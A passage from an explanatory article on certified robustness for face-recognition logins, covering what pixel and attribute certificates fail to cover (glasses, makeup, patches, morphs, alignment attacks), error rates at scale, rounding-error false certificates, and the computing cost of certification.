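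For now, the attribute certificate is more useful for testing matchers on generated people than for protecting Ana's login. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN's training photographs are presumably biased, which limits the variety of faces it generates, so a matcher could do well on the test and badly on the kinds of people StyleGAN rarely generates. The attribute directions are also entangled, and the budgets were chosen by eye, so a certificate for smiles up to 0.66 may include some ageing and some faces that a viewer would call a different person.

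### Glasses, makeup, patches and morphs

The table applies both certificates to six changes an operator might worry about. The pixel certificate has a radius of 1.1 around Ana's aligned crop. The lengths are rough estimates. They assume that frames change 500 pixels by half the brightness range, makeup changes 1,000 pixels by a tenth of it, and a 20-by-20-pixel patch changes by half of it. "Wrong kind" means that no radius, however large, would cover the change.

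| Change | Pixel certificate | Attribute certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames | Too large, about 19 | Wrong kind |
| Everyday makeup | Too large, about 5.5 | Wrong kind |
| Patch on the forehead | Too large, about 17 | Wrong kind |
| Altered enrolment photograph | Wrong kind | Wrong kind |
| Morph of two people, enrolled as Ana | Wrong kind | Wrong kind |
| Attack on alignment that shifts the crop by one pixel | Too large, about 10 | Wrong kind |

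At a radius of 1.1, the pixel certificate covers changing one pixel by half the brightness range, but not changing two pixels by that much. The eyeglasses attribute doesn't cover printed frames either. The ellipsoid from the earlier example includes ordinary glasses, as the generator draws them, up to a step of 0.41. But the attribute is a single number, so it can only move the face along one line, from bare eyes to a particular pair of glasses. Printed frames can carry any pattern, and Tremoço and colleagues cite an attack that used eyeglass frames designed to fool a matcher.

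Neither certificate covers makeup, though everyday makeup has little effect on accuracy. In tests by Kang and colleagues, digitally added makeup lowered ArcFace's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.0%, while a fringe with glasses lowered it to 98.0%. Stronger edits can have a larger effect. *AIFR* (2026) generated new faces from the embeddings of portraits that diffusion models had restyled with makeup or as anime. Some of the generated faces differed noticeably from the original person, for example in skin tone or beard.

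A patch needs a certificate designed for patches. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that methods similar to smoothing can provide one. For example, the bank could run the matcher on a vertical strip of the crop, 12 pixels wide, and take a majority vote over all 112 positions of the strip, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 20 pixels wide touches at most 31 of these strips. If the matcher accepts Ana on 88 strips, it still accepts her on at least 57 after the attack, which is a majority, so the patch cannot reverse the vote, whatever is printed on it. However, it is difficult to recognize anyone from a strip 12 pixels wide.

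The certificates treat Ana's template as fixed, so they do not cover changes to her enrolment photograph. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, define the decision on the pair of photographs, and point out that an attacker could alter either or both, although tests usually alter only one. The bank could smooth the pair too. It would treat the two crops as one input with 75,264 values, add noise to both and vote on acceptance. The certificate would then cover every pair of changes with

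√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖²) < R,

so a radius of 1.1 would allow a change of 0.7 to each photograph. The vote would probably be weaker with noise on both faces, and the bank would have to keep its customers' photographs instead of just their embeddings. No radius helps if Ben enrols his own face under Ana's name.

A morph is a blend of two faces that somebody submits for enrolment so that both people match it. Generators make blending easy, and *NAMESAKES* does it by averaging the latent codes of several faces and generating a face from the result. Suppose Ana's and Ben's embeddings have a cosine of 0.10 and the morph's embedding lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is then √((1 + 0.10)/2) ≈ 0.74. If a new photograph of Ana has a cosine of 0.70 with her embedding, and the remaining difference is unrelated to Ben, it scores about 0.52 against the morph. A similar photograph of Ben gets the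 same score, so at a threshold of 0.50 the bank lets both in. Both logins could have valid certificates, which would protect Ben's access as well as Ana's.

An attack on face detection or alignment takes effect before the crop exists. If the alignment step places Ana's eyes one pixel too far to the left, the whole crop shifts. If this changes each colour value by 0.05 on average, the total change has a length of 9.7. As with detection, the vote can cover this step if the bank adds noise to the camera image and runs the whole chain on every noisy copy. But the chain has to work under noise. Kang and colleagues tested three commercial services under Gaussian noise. The best lost nearly half of all faces and judged only 49% of pairs correctly overall. The other two lost 72% and 90% of faces. If the bank's chain did no better on Ana's noisy copies, the vote would reject her.

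### What attacks achieve and where a certificate helps

In the 2025 challenge run by Tremoço and colleagues, the winning matcher had an equal error rate of 4.1% on clean photographs and 25.9% under attack. The most successful attack altered the most significant bits of the colour values and evaded the matcher in 81.8% of attempts. Flipping one of these bits changes a value by half the range, so flipping five is enough to exceed a radius of 1.1. The grid of black lines, which succeeded in 71% of attempts, would have a length of about 47 if the lines were one pixel wide and eight pixels apart. The matcher was therefore weakest against changes far larger than any pixel certificate covers. Kang and colleagues also tested their corrupted photographs on ten models with existing defences, such as training on attacked images, and found only limited gains.

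Supporters of certification can reply that attack success rates are a poor guide to safety, because attacks improve. Voráček and Hein point out that many defences without a proof turned out much weaker than their designers thought. Suppose malicious software on Ana's phone changes every colour value in her crop by one step out of 255, up or down. The change has a length of √37,632/255 ≈ 0.76, which is inside her radius. Even an attacker who knows everything about the matcher and has unlimited computing time cannot choose steps that change the smoothed model's decision.

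This is a good answer for changes of one step, but changing every value by two steps gives a length of 1.52, which is outside the certificate. Software that can alter the photograph by one step can also alter it by fifty, so the bank would need another way to catch larger changes, such as a network trained to spot manipulated images. The best such network in the challenge missed 0.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean photographs. But an attacker who designed changes to get past that network might do much better, and the certificate would not limit that attacker.

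### When a bank issues a million certificates

With α = 0.001, on average up to one certification run in a thousand may give a radius that is too large because the noise drawn for that photograph happened to be too favourable. Such an error does harm only if an attacker finds a change that lies beyond the true radius but within the reported one. A false match rate of one in a thousand is a different quantity. It is the measured share of comparisons between strangers that the matcher accepts when nobody is attacking, and a false match can have a correct certificate.

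The errors are also usually small. If Ana's true share of the votes is 99%, even a one-in-a-million sample of 10,000 copies would overstate her radius by only about 3%. If her true share is above 99.931%, the bound cannot exceed it, so her certificate is never wrong. Voráček proposes a randomized bound that removes this slack and gives slightly larger radii.

However, α limits errors as a share of all runs, including those that end in abstention. Suppose the bank processes 100,000 poor photographs and certifies only 500. On average, up to about 100 runs could go wrong, which would be a fifth of the certificates issued. α alone does not rule this out, but the real proportion is probably far lower, because reaching a fifth would require nearly all the other photographs to have a vote share just below one half.

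A bank that issues a million certificates at α = 0.001 should allow for up to 1,000 errors. If it wants a 99.9% chance that all of them are right, it can set α to 0.001/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ per certificate. The chance of any error is then at most 0.001, even if the errors are not independent. With 9,900 votes out of 10,000 at σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius only from 1.11 to 1.06. The maximum radius, reached when all 10,000 votes agree, falls from 3.2σ to about 2.9σ.

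Voráček and Hein save time by drawing one set of noise samples and using it for every image. The chance of a wrong certificate is still at most α for each image, but one unrepresentative set can make many certified radii too large at once. The bound also assumes that the photograph is independent of the noise, so a bank that reused noise this way would have to keep it secret. Otherwise, someone could pick a photograph whose certified radius is too large under that noise.

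### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to 8.24 gives 8.25, while adding it to 0 gives 0.0123. The number of decimal places reveals which input the noise was added to, so a base model can behave differently around 8.24 and around 0. The proof relies on the noisy versions of one input overlapping with those of nearby inputs, and rounding can remove most of that overlap.

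Voráček and Hein used floating-point rounding errors to produce a false certificate. Their base model takes a single colour value, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the original value. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, the model returned 1 for practically every copy, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. But at 0, which is 0.82 away, it returned 1 for only 46% of copies, so the decision flipped inside the certified region. They also built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although a change of length 1 or less could flip each decision. A dishonest vendor could use the same method to fake certificates on a known test set.

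A matcher built in good faith is unlikely to contain anything like this. Voráček and Hein found that, on ordinary networks, protecting against rounding changed certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports rounding attacks that worked on smoothed models, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They suspect that the attacks succeeded by chance, after many tries against a vote over a limited number of noisy copies.

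Their repair rounds every noisy value to a fixed grid, such as the steps of 1/255 that images already use. The rounding becomes part of the base model, so the theorem still applies. Because the grid has a limited number of values, the program can draw the rounded value directly with the right probabilities instead of adding noise and rounding. In the example with one colour value, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. For 10,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph, the repair increased the time from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds when noise was reused, but to 129 seconds when each image received fresh noise.

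The same fix works for attribute noise. For an input between grid points, Voráček and Hein suggest certifying the nearest grid point and subtracting the distance to it from the radius. A generated face doesn't need this correction, because the original has the value 0 for all five attributes, which is on the grid. Rounding inside the generator doesn't invalidate the guarantee either, because the generator is part of the base model.

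### Ten thousand passes for one face

At 8.65 seconds per certificate, certifying a million logins a day would take 100 of the graphics processors used in that test, running continuously. Attribute certificates would take longer because every copy must also pass through the generator. The bank could avoid most of this computation by certifying a sample of photographs whenever it tests a new matcher and running only a short vote at each login.

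The bank can also run fewer passes by testing only whether the radius reaches a chosen target. With shaped noise at s = 1, for example, a certificate covers the identity-preserving region if the winner's true share of the votes is at least 84.1%. If the true share were exactly 84.1%, 40 votes would all agree with probability 0.841⁴⁰ ≈ 0.001. So if the bank draws 40 faces and the matcher returns the same name for all of them, the bank can certify the region at α = 0.001 without drawing the other 9,960.

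The bank can't simply draw more faces when the first 40 disagree, because the first test has already used all of α. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) handles this by sampling in stages. It starts with a small batch, stops if the target is certified or looks unattainable, and otherwise draws a new, much larger batch.

Voráček gives bounds that remain valid however often the operator checks them. One version updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allows an error of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ copies. These errors total at most α however long the sampling continues. At 8,192 copies, the allowed error is α/182, which widens the bound only slightly. Voráček reports that stopping as soon as the answer is clear greatly reduces the number of copies needed. A face whose true radius is close to the target still needs many copies, and an operator who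 stops early learns only that the radius is large enough, not how large it is.

An operator who doesn't need a proof can run each new version of a matcher on a fixed set of altered faces. Zhang and Sun built such a set and report that testing with it is more than 200 times faster than existing ways of evaluating robustness. The set includes faces with accessories, which change the image too much for the pixel certificate to cover. But passing the test shows only that the matcher resists those particular images, and an attacker can make others.
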